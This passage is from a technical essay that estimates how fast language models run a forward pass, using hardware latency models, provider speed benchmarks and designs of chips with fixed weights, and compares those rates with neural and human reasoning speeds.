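The chips can read from memory and calculate at the same time, so a pass takes as long as the slower of the two. Serving 64 conversations at once multiplies total throughput by 52 but reduces each user's speed by about a fifth compared with serving one conversation. These are ideal figures, and the benchmarks the article cites mostly reach 20% to 50% of them.

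The same hardware could process a 1,024-token prompt in about 37 milliseconds, but writing 1,024 tokens would take it about 13 seconds.

### Two early estimates

Spreading a model over more chips shortens the time it takes to read the weights, because each chip holds and reads only part of them. Two estimates of how short this could make a pass, both based on the A100 chip, differ by a factor of almost 30. In 2022, the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt calculated that a model like Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter transformer, could complete a pass in about 0.7 milliseconds. Erdil, who built on Steinhardt's analysis, estimated 20 milliseconds in 2024.

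| | Steinhardt (2022) | Erdil (2024) |
|---|---|---|
| Matrix multiplications in a row | 160 | 200 |
| Time for each | 4 to 5 µs | 100 µs |
| Time for a pass | About 0.7 ms | 20 ms |
| Passes per second | About 1,400 | 50 |

Both estimates assume two multiplications per layer instead of the standard four. That count suits models that run attention and the feedforward block in parallel. Nearly all the gap between the estimates comes from the time each multiplication takes, which depends on how much work each chip does in each one.

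At its peak of 312 trillion operations a second, an A100 can do about 31 billion operations in 100 microseconds, enough to multiply a 2,500-by-2,500 table of weights by a batch of 2,500 tokens. Steinhardt gave each chip a much smaller piece. For example, a block of 1,024 by 1,024 weights and a batch of 224 tokens needs about 0.5 billion operations. By his formula, one multiplication takes 1.2 microseconds if the chips are fully busy. He assumed that real chips would be busy 30% to 50% of the time and added about 1.5 microseconds for delays, for a total of 4 to 5 microseconds.

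Erdil's 100 microseconds is therefore the time for a multiplication that uses the chip efficiently. His estimate leaves out communication between chips. If each of his 200 multiplications took the 4.5-microsecond minimum instead, a pass would take 0.9 milliseconds, close to Steinhardt's figure.

In 2024, the fastest provider on Nvidia chips served Llama 3 70B, a model of Chinchilla's size, at about 150 tokens a second, or one token every 6.7 milliseconds. This is three times the speed that Erdil had given as the reason language models were not much faster, but about a tenth of Steinhardt's. The provider may have used drafting, in which case each pass took longer than 6.7 milliseconds.

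### Giving up hardware use for speed

Steinhardt also worked out how much speed a provider can gain by letting its chips sit idle. Suppose that each chip multiplies a block of m × m weights by a batch of b tokens, with two bytes for each number. It then performs

2m²b operations

and moves

2m² + 4mb bytes,

where 2m² is for the weights and 4mb is for the tokens' numbers going in and out. If m and b are both k times smaller, the operations fall by a factor of k³ and the bytes by only k². Moving the data now takes longer than the arithmetic, so the multiplication finishes k² times sooner. In that time the chip could do k times more arithmetic than it has been given, so it is busy only 1/k of the time.

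The cost per token rises by a factor of k. Covering the whole matrix takes k² times as many chips for 1/k² of the time, so each pass uses the same total chip time but processes 1/k as many tokens. By this reasoning, a provider could keep quadrupling the speed indefinitely by doubling the cost per token each time.

Chips that share a multiplication each hold only part of the table of weights, so each can calculate only part of every sum. They must exchange their partial sums and add them before the next multiplication can start. This exchange, called an all-reduce, has a fixed start-up delay that doesn't shrink with the size of the job. Steinhardt put the delay at around 1.5 microseconds. In his 2025 paper for the research organisation Epoch AI, Erdil gives larger figures for the H100, with 4 microseconds to launch each multiplication and at least 6.8 to start each exchange, or at least 10.8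 in total.

The table shows what these delays do to the trade. It assumes a matrix of 8,192 by 8,192 weights and chips with the A100's arithmetic speed and a memory that delivers 2 trillion bytes a second:

| k (cost per token) | Block of weights | Batch | Chips | Moving the data | With 1.5 µs of delay | With 10.8 µs of delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,024 × 1,024 | 224 | 64 | 1.51 µs | 3.0 µs | 12.3 µs |
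| 2 | 512 × 512 | 112 | 256 | 0.38 µs | 1.9 µs | 11.2 µs |
| 4 | 256 × 256 | 56 | 1,024 | 0.09 µs | 1.6 µs | 10.9 µs |
| 8 | 128 × 128 | 28 | 4,096 | 0.02 µs | 1.5 µs | 10.8 µs |

Without delays, paying eight times as much per token would make the multiplication 64 times faster. With the shorter delay it becomes twice as fast, and with the longer one it becomes 14% faster. Steinhardt had noted that paying more would stop buying speed once delays of one or two microseconds took up most of the time. His estimate was too optimistic mainly because the delays in ordinary software are several times longer.

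### Why more chips eventually slow a pass down

The table treats the delay as constant, but an exchange takes longer as more chips take part, because the partial sums have to travel through more of them. In a simplified version of his 2025 model, Erdil describes the time for a pass as

time = 2a(√N − 1) + M/N,

where N is the number of chips, M is the time one chip would need to read all the weights, and a is the number of exchanges in a row multiplied by the time for one hop between chips. The square root appears because engineers cut the matrix both ways, into a grid, and each chip exchanges sums only with the others in its row or column.

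For Llama 3 70B with two-byte weights on H100s, M is about 42 milliseconds. Its 80 layers with four exchanges each, at one microsecond per hop, make a equal to 0.32 milliseconds. The formula then gives:

| H100 chips | Reading weights | Exchanging sums | Whole pass | Passes per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42.4 ms | 0 | 42.4 ms | 24 |
| 8 | 5.3 ms | 1.2 ms | 6.5 ms | 154 |
| 26 | 1.6 ms | 2.6 ms | 4.3 ms | 235 |
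| 64 | 0.7 ms | 4.5 ms | 5.1 ms | 194 |
| 256 | 0.2 ms | 9.6 ms | 9.8 ms | 102 |

The first row is hypothetical, since an H100 has only 80 gigabytes of memory and the weights take up 140. The fastest arrangement uses (M/a)^(2/3) chips, which is 26 here. Using more chips than that makes the pass slower, however much the provider is willing to spend.

The simplified formula leaves out fixed delays of 10.8 microseconds per multiplication. An 80-layer model does 320 multiplications in a row, so these delays add up to 3.5 milliseconds and limit it to about 290 passes a second on H100s with this software, however many chips it uses. For the 62 layers of Gemma 3 27B, the same calculation gives 2.7 milliseconds, or about 370 passes a second. Some communication methods are slower, including one Erdil mentions that takes 30 microseconds to combine a single byte on a server of eight H100s.

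At these speeds, the network's delay matters much more than its capacity. Erdil estimates that capacity becomes the main constraint only when chips exchange more than about 10 megabytes at a time, which would take a batch of 500 or more tokens per chip.

### Model size and memory speed

When the best number of chips is large, the shortest possible pass in the simplified model takes approximately

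time ≈ 3 × a^(2/3) × M^(1/3).

Doubling memory speed halves *M*, which shortens the pass by about 21%. Halving the delay between chips halves *a*, which shortens the pass by 37%.

M grows in proportion to the model's parameter count P. A larger model also tends to have more layers, which increases a. In the dense models that Erdil considers, the number of layers grows roughly as P^(1/4). Then a^(2/3) grows as P^(1/6) and M^(1/3) grows as P^(1/3), so the time for the whole pass grows as P^(1/2). A model four times as large takes about twice as long to produce each token.

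Google's measurements of its PaLM models on TPU chips fit the square-root rule well. The best time per token was 4 milliseconds with 8 billion parameters, 13 with 62 billion and 32 with 540 billion. Starting from the smallest model's time, the rule predicts 11 and 33 milliseconds for the larger two. Erdil warns against reading too much into this agreement, because the simplified model ignores several effects that happen to cancel out.

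A chip made by the startup Groq also provides a good test of the cube root for memory speed. It keeps a model's weights in on-chip memory, with a speed of up to 80 trillion bytes a second, 24 times the H100's. The cube root of 24 is 2.9, and in 2024 Groq's service was generally two to three times as fast as the fastest provider using Nvidia chips.

Newer generations of graphics chips have also been only modestly faster. For Llama 3 70B with one-byte weights, Erdil's full model gives a maximum of 105 tokens a second on Nvidia's V100, 132 on the A100 and 152 on the H100. The newer chips mainly reduced the number of chips needed, from 102 to 32 to 24.

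### The price of speed

In the simplified model, running at the highest speed costs only about three times the minimum per token. That is unrealistic because the formula assumes unlimited network capacity. In the full model, every additional conversation adds data to each exchange, so a provider must serve smaller batches to go faster, and the cost per token rises steeply.

For GPT-4, an extreme example, Erdil calculates a maximum of 106 tokens a second, using a 2023 industry report on its design and assuming that the provider uses drafting. That speed requires 460 H100s working on one conversation. At his assumed rent of $2 an hour per chip, a million tokens would cost about $2,400. A more economical arrangement runs at 61 tokens a second on 100 chips with a batch of 213, and costs $4.53 per million tokens. The maximum speed is about 70% faster but costs more than 500 times as much per token.

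The same pattern holds for smaller models. Llama 3 70B would cost about $0.11 per million tokens if the chips' arithmetic units were always busy. At 69 tokens a second, the model's estimate of a good compromise for customers who care a lot about speed, it would cost $0.52. The speeds chatbot users see are therefore mostly a choice about price, and are well below what the hardware could deliver.

### Measured speeds

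Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models, regularly measures how fast commercial providers generate tokens within one conversation. *Gemma 3 27B Instruct APIプロバイダーのベンチマークと分析*, a Japanese edition of its provider comparison, lists five speeds for Gemma 3 27B in September 2026, ranging from 22.5 tokens a second at DeepInfra to 58.3 at Amazon with prompts of 10,000 tokens.

Amazon's figure of 58.3 tokens a second works out to 17 milliseconds per token. An H100 would take about 16 milliseconds to read the model's 54 gigabytes of two-byte weights at its peak rate, so Amazon's speed is roughly what one such chip could manage without drafting. The match may be a coincidence, since a provider could reach the same speed with several chips and a large batch.

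Google's newer Gemma 4 31B is a better model for comparing hardware, because providers run it on several kinds of chip. In August 2026, Artificial Analysis measured the speed of public services and recorded 296 tokens a second at Modular, which used a four-bit format for the weights, and 488 at SambaNova, which designs its own chips. The slowest of the eleven providers generated about 9 tokens a second.

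The highest speeds come from chips that keep the weights in on-chip memory. Cerebras, which builds processors the size of a whole silicon wafer, reports 1,851 tokens a second for the same model. Tom's Hardware's *Hot Chips 2026* (2026) gives 3,431 tokens a second for Nvidia's Groq 3 LPX, a rack of 256 chips.

For larger models, Cerebras (2026) reports 981 tokens a second on Kimi K2.6, an open mixture-of-experts model with a trillion parameters. That was 6.7 times the speed of the next-fastest provider using graphics chips, which implies that provider reached about 146 tokens a second. Er (2026), in *Accelerating GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast*, reports up to 750 tokens a second for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on Cerebras hardware.

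| Model | Parameters | Provider or hardware | Tokens per second | Tester | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 27 billion | Amazon | 58.3 | Artificial Analysis | September 2026 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 31 billion | Modular | 296 | Artificial Analysis | August 2026 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 31 billion | SambaNova | 488 | Artificial Analysis | August 2026 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 31 billion | Cerebras | 1,851 | Artificial Analysis, according to Cerebras | 2026 |
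| Gemma 4 31B | 31 billion | Groq 3 LPX | 3,431 | Artificial Analysis, according to Tom's Hardware | August 2026 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 1 trillion | Cerebras | 981 | Artificial Analysis, according to Cerebras | May 2026 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Undisclosed | Cerebras | Up to 750 | The company itself | August 2026 |

Artificial Analysis tested the Groq rack on a private service with no other users, sending 50 requests one at a time with a context of 100,000 tokens. The public services were also handling other customers' requests. The Groq rack's fourfold lead over the next-fastest service, a public one that reached 870 tokens a second, is therefore partly due to the absence of other users.

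On-chip memory almost eliminates the time for reading weights. Each chip in the Groq rack can read all of its roughly 500 megabytes in about 3 microseconds, whereas an H100 needs 24 milliseconds to read its 80 gigabytes. Most of the remaining time goes to communication between chips, since a message takes 350 nanoseconds to pass from one to the next. Each chip holds so little that a model has to be spread over many of them. Gemma 4 31B needs about 62 for its weights alone, and a trillion-parameter model would need several racks.

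This design also lets a provider serve many people without slowing each one down. Cerebras explains in VentureBeat's *Cerebras says its chips run a trillion parameter AI model* that different layers occupy different parts of the hardware, so each layer can work on a different user's token. Suppose a model's 62 layers occupy 62 areas and a token passes through all of them in one millisecond. Each user then gets 1,000 tokens a second and, if every area is busy, 62 users get 62,000 tokens a second in total.

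### From tokens to passes

Measured token speed equals passes per second only if each pass produces one token. Cerebras says it uses speculative decoding for Kimi K2.6. If its drafts were as successful as in the earlier example, with 3.36 tokens per pass of the large model, 981 tokens a second would correspond to about 290 passes a second.

Drafting probably explains some of the speeds on graphics chips too. Erdil found that his model could not match the leading provider's combination of speed and price for Llama 3 70B in 2024 without drafting. In his calculations, drafting raises the speed of Llama 3 70B from 69 to 95 tokens a second, and that of the much larger Llama 3.1 405B from 35 to 71, at roughly the same cost. The speedup is smaller than the number of tokens per pass because the small model's passes take time and the best batch size changes.

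The fixed delays can help us judge which speed claims involve drafting. With four multiplications per layer at 10.8 microseconds each, a layer takes at least 43 microseconds on H100s. Xiaomi claims one millisecond per token on a server with eight graphics chips, which is enough time for at most 23 layers at these delays. A deeper model would need drafting, or software and chips with much shorter delays.

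Nvidia reported 10,996 tokens a second for Gemma 4 31B on the Groq rack, about three times the independent figure. That is 91 microseconds per token. If each pass produced one token and the model has about as many layers as Gemma 3 27B, each layer would have 1.5 microseconds, barely enough for four messages between chips. The rack probably produces more than one token per pass, unless most of each layer's exchanges stay within a chip.

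Text diffusion models may generate even more tokens per forward pass. The programmer Willison (2026) received 2,409 tokens in 4.4 seconds from Google's DiffusionGemma. That is more than 500 tokens a second, but it may have taken far fewer than 500 passes a second.

The hardware pass rate to compare with neurons is therefore a range. If drafting yields between one and 3.36 tokens per pass, Gemma 3 27B served by Amazon completes 17 to 58 passes a second. Gemma 4 31B completes roughly 550 to 1,850 on Cerebras and 1,020 to 3,430 on the Groq rack.

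## How much faster a forward pass could become

At 3,430 passes a second, the highest rate estimated for the Groq rack, a 1.5 GHz clock would tick more than 400,000 times during each pass. The careful version of the clock-rate argument is about what physics permits rather than what current hardware achieves, so it would still hold if someone could build hardware that finished a pass in a few thousand cycles. Whether that is possible depends on the chain of arithmetic inside a pass, how far signals have to travel, how much heat the machine gives off and how quickly it can read its weights.

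### The chain of arithmetic

The serial depth of a matrix product grows slowly with its size, from 11 rounds of arithmetic for 1,000 rows and columns to 21 for a million. One participant in the debate over Erdil's post argued from this that a million-fold speed-up of human-level thought is probably feasible as a long-term project.

A forward pass strings hundreds of these products together. For Gemma 3 27B on a 1.5 GHz chip with unlimited hardware, the gate counts given earlier imply these limits:

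| Gates in a row | Cycles per gate | Time for a pass | Passes per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11,662 (hand count) | 8 | 62 µs | 16,000 |
| 5,332 (Redwood's formula) | 8 | 28 µs | 35,000 |
| 5,332 (Redwood's formula) | 1 | 3.6 µs | 280,000 |

The last row is optimistic because, although a chip can add two low-precision whole numbers in one cycle, normalisations need divisions, which take several. The limits are 40 to 760 times higher than the 370 passes a second that start-up delays allow on H100s. They leave out the time for moving data and assume that no operation waits for a free arithmetic unit.

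### A multiplier for every weight

The design with 175 billion multipliers that an engineer proposed in a reply to *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* would meet this assumption. He estimated that an H100 has about 564,000 multipliers by dividing its 16-bit arithmetic speed by its clock rate, and concluded that the design would need 310,384 times as much silicon. At 814 square millimetres per chip, that is about 250 square metres, nearly the area of a tennis court.

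The area estimate could be too low or too high. Nvidia counts a multiplication and the addition that follows it as two operations, so an H100 has about half as many multipliers as he assumed, which doubles the estimated area. But most of an H100 is not multipliers. At 20,000 transistors each, 175 billion multipliers need 3.5 quadrillion transistors. The densest 5-nanometre process packs about 138 million into a square millimetre, which would bring the area down to 25 square metres before wiring.

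To estimate the speed, the engineer allowed ten cycles per layer, one for the multiplications and nine for everything else. He assumed that a person takes 300 milliseconds to react and that about 187 of them are available for neural steps of one millisecond each, which makes a chain of 187 layers. A chip would need 1,870 cycles to run them. To be a million times faster than the person, the chip would have to run at about 6 GHz, even after counting the time saved by replacing nerves with optical fibres. At the H100's 1.755 GHz, his method gives a speed-up of about 280,000 times.

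A transformer layer needs more than ten cycles because it has six matrix multiplications in a row. At ten cycles per multiplication, a 96-layer model would take 5,760 cycles, or 3.3 microseconds, per forward pass. That is about 300,000 passes a second, close to the most generous limit in the table.

Such a machine would waste nearly all its silicon on a single conversation, because each multiplier would work for one cycle in 5,760. To keep the multipliers busy, it would have to serve thousands of conversations at once, each at a different point in the model, producing about 1.7 billion tokens a second in total. The engineer did not expect anyone to build it. He thought that slower, shared hardware would earn more from the same silicon and power, and that in 2024 extra speed had little value because models went wrong within minutes of working alone. Physical work would also limit the benefit,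 since robots and cameras cannot respond a million times faster.

### Distance

Erdil objected that a machine's size limits its speed. He calculated that 10¹⁵ multipliers, matching a high estimate of the number of synapses in a brain, would cover about two square kilometres. Light takes 3.3 microseconds to travel a kilometre, so a signal could cross the machine only about 300,000 times a second. That is 300 times the 1,000 neural steps a second that the engineer had assumed, rather than a million times, and any step that needed several crossings would be slower.

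The objection depends on how many multipliers the machine has. With the engineer's figure for silicon per multiplier, the distances are:

| Multipliers | Area | Side of a square | Crossings per second at the speed of light |
|---|---|---|---|
| 175 billion | 250 m² | 16 m | 19 million |
| 10¹⁴ | 0.14 km² | 380 m | 790,000 |
| 10¹⁵ | 1.4 km² | 1.2 km | 250,000 |

The engineer replied that nobody would build one enormous chip with a single clock. He would use something like 10,000 chips, with a cluster for each layer and optical links between them. Every chip would keep its full clock rate, and messages between distant chips would take more cycles. Erdil asked whether this would not affect the time per token in much the same way.

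He was right, because a dependent step has to wait for its input however fast the local clock is. But splitting the machine by layers shortens the trip, because a signal then has to cross only the area that holds the current layer before moving on to a neighbour. If 100 layers share the largest machine equally, each covers a square 120 metres wide, which light crosses in 0.4 microseconds. With six crossings per layer, a pass takes 240 microseconds, or about 4,000 passes a second. With the same layout, signals in the 175-billion-weight model travel for 3.2 microseconds per pass, about as long as its arithmetic takes. Distance therefore rules out a very fast machine of brain size at this density, but it slows a model of GPT-3's size by only a factor of two.

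### Heat and memory

Shrinking the machine would shorten the distances, but heat could become a problem. The earlier power-density argument relies on a 100,000-fold gap between a desktop processor and a brain.

Part of the gap in power density comes from the chip's inefficiency. By Erdil's figures, an H100 does the same arithmetic as a brain but draws 35 times the power. In arithmetic per cubic centimetre, the chip does about 1,200 times as much as a brain. The comparison also treats a processor one millimetre thick as a solid block. Heat has to leave through a surface, so a thicker stack of chips needs coolant between its layers.

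Heat and distance can be combined in one estimate. Take Erdil's equivalence of one H100 to one brain again, and suppose that a machine s times faster than a brain needs s of these chips laid side by side. The square they form has a side of 2.85 × √s centimetres. Light crosses it in 0.095 × √s nanoseconds, while a neural step of 10 milliseconds shrinks to 10⁷/s nanoseconds:

| Speed relative to a brain (s) | Side of the square | Time for light to cross | Time for one neural step |
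|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 2.9 m | 9.5 ns | 1,000 ns |
| 100,000 | 9 m | 30 ns | 100 ns |
| 220,000 | 13 m | 45 ns | 45 ns |
| 1,000,000 | 29 m | 95 ns | 10 ns |

A signal could no longer cross the machine within one neural step if the speed-up exceeded about 220,000. Better chips would raise this limit only slowly. If each operation took a tenth of the silicon, the limit would rise by a factor of the cube root of ten, to about 480,000.

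Stacking the chips instead of laying them out in a square would help more. Boards tiled with these chips and spaced two centimetres apart would fit the million-fold machine into a cube 2.5 metres wide, which light crosses in 8 nanoseconds. Most signals would not have to cross the whole cube, since most connections in a brain are short. The cube would give off 700 megawatts of heat, a little under half the power per litre of a typical nuclear reactor's core. This is physically possible, but no one has cooled a computer on anything like this scale.

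The estimate also assumes that the chips are always busy, but memory would prevent that. An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second but can read only 3.3 × 10¹² bytes a second from memory. If every weight takes one byte and is used for one multiplication and one addition, the chip can read weights fast enough for only about one in 150 of the operations it could do. Language models get around this by batching, which uses each weight for many sequences at once, but a single fast stream of thought has no other sequences to batch with.

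### Model neurons in fast circuits

One way around the memory problem is to build each neuron as a physical circuit. A small capacitor stands for the cell's membrane, and its voltage rises with input and leaks away as the cell's does. The earlier equation for the time a neuron takes to fire still applies, but the time constant τ now depends on the sizes of the components. Engineers can shorten τ from 20 milliseconds to 200 nanoseconds, which makes the whole circuit run 100,000 times faster than the cell.

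FACETS, a project that the European Union began funding in 2005, built prototypes that ran at this speed. It aimed to put about 200,000 model neurons and 50 million synapses on one silicon wafer. Physicists at Heidelberg University later chose lower speeds, and their BrainScaleS-2 chip runs 512 model neurons about 1,000 times faster than biological ones.

These are the clearest demonstrations that neuron-like steps can run thousands of times faster in silicon, because the circuits carry out something close to an actual neural step. But the networks are tiny. Even the planned wafer had only one neuron for every 430,000 in a human brain, and 250 synapses per neuron compared with thousands in the brain. The model neurons are also far simpler than the pyramidal cell that took a seven-layer network to imitate.

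Scaling up would bring back the communication problem. If neurons average one spike per second of biological time, 200,000 of them running 100,000 times faster send 20 billion spikes a second. A whole brain would send 430,000 times as many. A one-millisecond delay between cells would shrink to 10 nanoseconds, and light travels only three metres in that time. No one knows how to wire such a network so that it thinks, either.

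### Language models fixed in silicon

Designers of language-model chips know what to compute, so their problem is getting the weights to the arithmetic. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) gives a simple ceiling for one conversation without drafting:

tokens per second ≈ memory speed ÷ size of the weights.

An 8-billion-parameter model with four-bit weights takes up four billion bytes, so a phone that reads 77 billion bytes a second can write at most about 19 tokens a second with it. According to *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (2026), chipmakers had not yet designed a GPU or TPU solely for running language models, and existing ones are poorly suited to generating tokens. Some of the possible speedup therefore comes from specializing chips for this work.

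The Canadian startup Taalas removed the memory term from the formula by building a model's weights into the chip's circuits. Its HC1 chip runs only Llama 3.1 8B, which Meta released in 2024. In *The path to ubiquitous AI*, Bajic reports 17,000 tokens a second for each user. A machine that read four-bit weights from memory would need to read 68 trillion bytes a second to match that speed, about as much as 20 H100s can read.

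According to the newsletter article *Hardwired* (2026), the Taalas chip holds the weights in a permanent memory that also does the multiplying, beside ordinary fast memory for the KV cache. The article puts Cerebras at about 1,900 tokens a second on the same model, a ninth of the Taalas chip's speed. Taalas says the chip has an area of 815 square millimetres and 53 billion transistors, or fewer than seven per weight.

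If each pass produces one token, a pass takes 59 microseconds and each of the model's 32 layers takes 1.8 microseconds. By Redwood's formula, with about 2,000 tokens of text, the model is 2,432 gates deep, so each gate takes about 24 nanoseconds. A 1 GHz chip could in principle run the pass 24 times faster, at one gate per cycle.

Taalas made the measurement itself, using 1,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output. Financial Express' *Taalas HC1 AI chip hype explained* (2026) gives a measured range of 14,357 to 16,960 tokens per second, slightly below the headline figure, and *Hardwired* found no independent tests as of March 2026. Willison (2026) wrote in *Taalas serves Llama 3.1 8B at 17,000 tokens/second* that the public demo was so fast that a video of it would look like a screenshot, but he didn't time it. Bajic acknowledges that storing the weights in three and six bits made the model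 somewhat worse than the version that runs on graphics chips, so part of the speed comes at the expense of quality.

A new model needs a new chip, which Taalas says it can make in two months. Small changes don't need a new chip, because the existing one accepts adapters, sets of extra weights that fine-tune the fixed ones. AMD agreed in 2026 to buy Taalas for about $2.9 billion and plans to use the technology in its Instinct line of AI chips, according to Tech.eu's *AMD acquires AI chip startup Taalas for $2.9B* (2026).

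Hardwired versions of larger models are still at the design stage. *Taalas HC1*, another newsletter article, quotes a simulated speed of about 12,000 tokens a second per user for DeepSeek R1, which has 671 billion parameters, running across many chips. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, reports more than 700 tokens a second for the same model on OpenAI's Jalapeño chip, which loads its weights as software, with one user and one token per pass. The simulated speed is about 17 times the speed reported for Jalapeño.

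The total speed of a fixed-weight design can be much higher than the speed a single user gets. In *Hardwired-Neurons Language Processing Units as General-Purpose Cognitive Substrates*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) designed, but did not build, a 16-chip machine for gpt-oss-120B, an open OpenAI model with about 120 billion parameters. They report a speed of 249,960 tokens a second, 5,555 times their figure for an H100 and 85 times their figure for a Cerebras system. That total covers up to 216 conversations at once, and when all 216 are running, each gets about 1,160 tokens a second. Their Cerebras figure is 2,940 tokens a second, which appears to be the speed of one conversation. If so, the new design would be slower for a single user.

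At 1,160 tokens a second, each of the model's 36 layers takes about 24 microseconds, or 24,000 cycles at the planned 1 GHz, even though the weights no longer have to move. A layer's chain of arithmetic is probably around 100 gates long. Much of the remaining time presumably goes to reading the cached tokens and adding up partial sums across chips.

Their main contribution is a way to use less silicon. A four-bit weight can take only 16 values, so for each sum the chip can group the 2,880 inputs by weight, add up each group, and multiply each total by its weight. This takes 16 multiplications instead of 2,880. The metal wiring determines which group each input joins. By their estimate, this cuts the cost of the masks that print the chips by a factor of 112, from at least $6 billion. The complete design would cost about $184 million to prepare, and a new set of weights would cost $44 million.

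The design also shortens the distance signals must travel. It uses about 0.11 square micrometres of silicon per weight, and the existing HC1 uses 0.10, both around 1/13,000 of the engineer's estimate. At that density, Erdil's 10¹⁵ connections would cover about 110 square metres, and light could cross that area 29 million times a second instead of 300,000. His machine was a kilometre wide because it gave each weight a full 16-bit multiplier. However, fixed weights can't learn, so such a machine could run a trained network but not change it, except through a small set of adjustable weights.

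### Demonstrated, proposed and possible speeds

Some forecasts combine hardware like this with software changes. In *LLMs Can Be Faster Than You Think*, Gwern starts from a programming task that took a model on Cerebras hardware 1.5 seconds and lists ten ways to speed it up. He says he would not be surprised if together they cut the time to about 10 milliseconds, a 150-fold speedup.

Several of his ten ways would not make a forward pass faster. A terser programming language and a shorter chain of thought reduce the number of passes, and running ten copies and picking the best answer improves quality without making the chain much longer. Others, such as fusing several layers into one, change the model and might make it worse. His idea of running circuits at 100 GHz in a pool of coolant is the least certain, since ordinary processors reach physical power limits at around 5 GHz.

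| System | Speed | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Small networks of model neurons | 1,000 to 100,000 times biology | Built |
| Llama 3.1 8B with fixed weights | Up to 17,000 tokens a second | Built, tested by its maker |
| DeepSeek R1 on Jalapeño | Over 700 tokens a second | Built, reported by SemiAnalysis |
| gpt-oss-120B with fixed weights | About 1,160 tokens a second per user | Chip layout and simulation |
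| DeepSeek R1 with fixed weights | About 12,000 tokens a second | Simulation |
| A programming task with every improvement | 150 times faster | Guess |
| Gemma 3 27B with unlimited hardware | 16,000 to 280,000 passes a second | Bound from the chain of arithmetic |
| Brain-sized network on a flat array of H100-like chips | 220,000 times a brain | Bound from distance, if memory were free |

A shallower circuit or a denser machine would raise these bounds. But for a large model, both are well below the ten-million-fold ratio of clock rates, even ignoring the cost of hardware.

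## The speed ratio under each way of counting

The same model can be 30 times slower than the same brain or 200 million times faster, depending only on which steps we compare.

The brain completes about 100 neural steps a second. If the neuron is a simple one, each step is 16 gates deep, which makes 1,600 sequential gates a second. In deliberate thought, the brain completes about five mental operations a second (range 2 to 12), each depending on the one before.

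The model is Gemma 3 27B, with an assumed speed of 50 tokens a second and one token per forward pass. Each pass is 62 layers, 373 matrix multiplications or at most 11,662 gates long, depending on the unit counted, and has room for about three lookups.

That speed is ordinary for graphics chips. LMSpeed's *gemma-3-it* lists 54 and 78 tokens a second for two services that run the model, from five tests each. Cerebras says its 1,851 tokens a second on Gemma 4 31B is 35 times the speed of a typical service on graphics chips, which would make the typical speed about 53. NVIDIA gives about 60 for the most popular AI agents.

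### Ratios at 50 tokens a second

A chip with a 1 GHz clock completes a billion cycles a second. Dividing that by 100 neural steps a second gives a ratio of 10,000,000. This calculation does not use the model's token speed.

Gemma completes 62 × 50 = 3,100 layer-steps a second. If one layer-step corresponds to one neural step, the ratio is 3,100 ÷ 100 = 31.

A matrix multiplication is arguably a closer match for a neural step than a whole layer is, because each number in its output is a weighted sum of inputs, like the sum a simple neuron computes. Gemma completes 373 × 50 = 18,650 matrix multiplications a second, for a ratio of 187.

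In gates, the model's rate is 11,662 × 50 = 583,100 a second and the brain's is 1,600, so the ratio is about 364.

An English token averages about three quarters of a word, so 50 tokens a second is 37.5 words a second. People read silently at about 240 words a minute, or four a second, which makes the model about nine times faster. The survey by Zheng and Meister gives 160 words a minute as the recommended speaking pace for presentations and 120 for an expert typist. The model is about 14 times faster than the speaker and 19 times faster than the typist.

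*Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* describes 50 tokens a second as not too far from human reading speed, but by this calculation it is nearly ten times as fast. Human reading speed is also an odd comparison for a model's writing speed, because the model has its own way of reading. The 70-billion-parameter model described earlier could in theory process a 1,024-token prompt in about 37 milliseconds, roughly 5,000 times as fast as a person reads. Almost all of that advantage comes from parallel work.

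The model's rate of reasoning steps depends on how much of its writing advances the argument. If every pass completed three lookups and the next pass built on the result, Gemma would complete 150 dependent steps a second, 30 times the brain's five. But the 1,000-token answer in the earlier example had a chain of only 30 written results. Gemma would take 20 seconds to write it, completing 1.5 written steps a second, or 0.3 times the brain's rate. The true ratio for that answer is between 0.3 and 30, depending on how many steps the model takes without writing them down.

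### Ratios at the fastest independently measured speed

The fastest independently measured speed for a comparable model is 3,431 tokens a second, which Artificial Analysis recorded for Gemma 4 31B on Nvidia's Groq 3 LPX rack. Artificial Analysis' *Gemma 3 27B Instruct API Provider Benchmarking & Analysis* suggests that customers consider Gemma 4 31B in place of Gemma 3 27B. Both are dense models from Google. By Redwood's rule that depth grows as the fourth root of the parameter count, Gemma 4 should be only about 4% deeper, so Gemma 3's layer and gate counts are close enough to use here.

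If each pass produced one token, the rack would complete 62 × 3,431 = 212,722 layer-steps a second, for a ratio of about 2,130. Counted in gates, the rate would be 11,662 × 3,431, or about 40 million a second, and dividing by 1,600 gives a ratio of about 25,000.

But the rack probably produces more than one token per pass, as the delays between its chips suggested. vLLM (2026), a project that develops software for running language models, examines five drafting methods, including one made for Gemma 4. Nvidia does not say whether the rack used drafting in the speed tests, but the results hint that it did. Shortening the context from 100,000 tokens to 10,000 barely changed the speed, which was 3,382 tokens a second with the shorter context. In Nvidia's own test on a set of coding questions, the median speed rose to 4,767 tokens a second, and a fifth of the questions ran at more than 5,500.

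Every pass goes through the same layers whatever the text is about, so a model that produces one token per pass should run at nearly the same speed on every question. Drafting makes the speed depend on how predictable the text is, and code is often easy to predict. Some of the difference between the tests could come from how tokens were counted, since Artificial Analysis uses one standard tokenizer for every model and the coding test may have used another. A different tokenizer would not explain why speeds varied so much within the coding test.

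At the 3.36 tokens per pass from the earlier drafting example, 3,431 tokens a second takes about 1,021 passes. The table gives the ratios for both cases, counting only the large model's passes:

| Unit (model against brain) | Model's rate at 50 tokens a second | Brain's rate | Ratio at 50 tokens a second | Ratio at 3,431, one token per pass | Ratio at 3,431, with drafting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
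| Clock cycles against neural steps | 1 billion | 100 | 10,000,000 | 10,000,000 | 10,000,000 |
| Gates against gates | 583,100 | 1,600 | 364 | 25,000 | 7,400 |
| Matrix multiplications against neural steps | 18,650 | 100 | 187 | 12,800 | 3,800 |
| Layer-steps against neural steps | 3,100 | 100 | 31 | 2,130 | 630 |
| Reasoning steps, three in every pass | 150 | 5 | 30 | 2,060 | 610 |
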